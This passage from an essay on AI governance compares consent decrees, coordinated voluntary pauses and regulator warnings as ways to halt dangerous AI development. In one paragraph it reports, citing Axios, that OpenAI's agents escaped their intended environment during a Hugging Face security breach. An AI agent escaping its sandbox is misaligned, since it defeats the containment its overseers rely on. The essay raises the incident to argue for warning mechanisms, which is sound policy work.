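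The most serious weakness of a consent decree is that it covers only companies the government already has grounds to sue. A careful developer that has broken no law could still train the first dangerous model, and the regulator would have no decree against it. Slow negotiation adds to the problem. Philips and the government took eighteen months to agree on their main terms, and AI developers can release several models in that time.

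A regulator might also use the shutdown power to punish a company that had offended the government, and a judge who could overturn only arbitrary decisions might not stop it. A decree could reduce that risk by limiting each shutdown to 30 days unless a judge extended it.

### A warning that leads other firms to stop

UPS and FedEx grounded their MD-11s on Boeing's advice, without being ordered to or having to agree with each other. AI developers could try something similar. If one company discovered a dangerous capability or failure, it could warn the others, and they could stop work on similar models.

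Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme for coordinating pauses among AI developers, which Felstead describes. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause development of similar models. Work resumes once the danger has been investigated and reduced and the models meet set safety thresholds. In the loosest version, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. In stricter versions, the developers sign an agreement or each hire the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses.

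The security breach at Hugging Face would have been a good occasion to warn other AI developers. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended environment. Other developers train agents by similar methods, so they had reason to ask whether their own agents could escape too.

The comparison is imperfect because Boeing knew the aircraft better than the airlines did and was not competing with them. An AI developer that told its rivals to stop would benefit if they obeyed, especially if it could continue itself. The rivals would also know their own models better than it did, and could easily decide that theirs were different. Western Global was still flying the morning after it received a warning from a source much more credible than a rival developer would be.

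An independent auditor would be more believable than a competitor, but Felstead considers relying on an auditor legally riskier than purely voluntary pausing, because one company's failed test would still suppress another's output. It would be safer for the developer to warn a regulator, which could examine the evidence and write to each company separately. The regulator would need the power to get answers from companies that ignored its letter.
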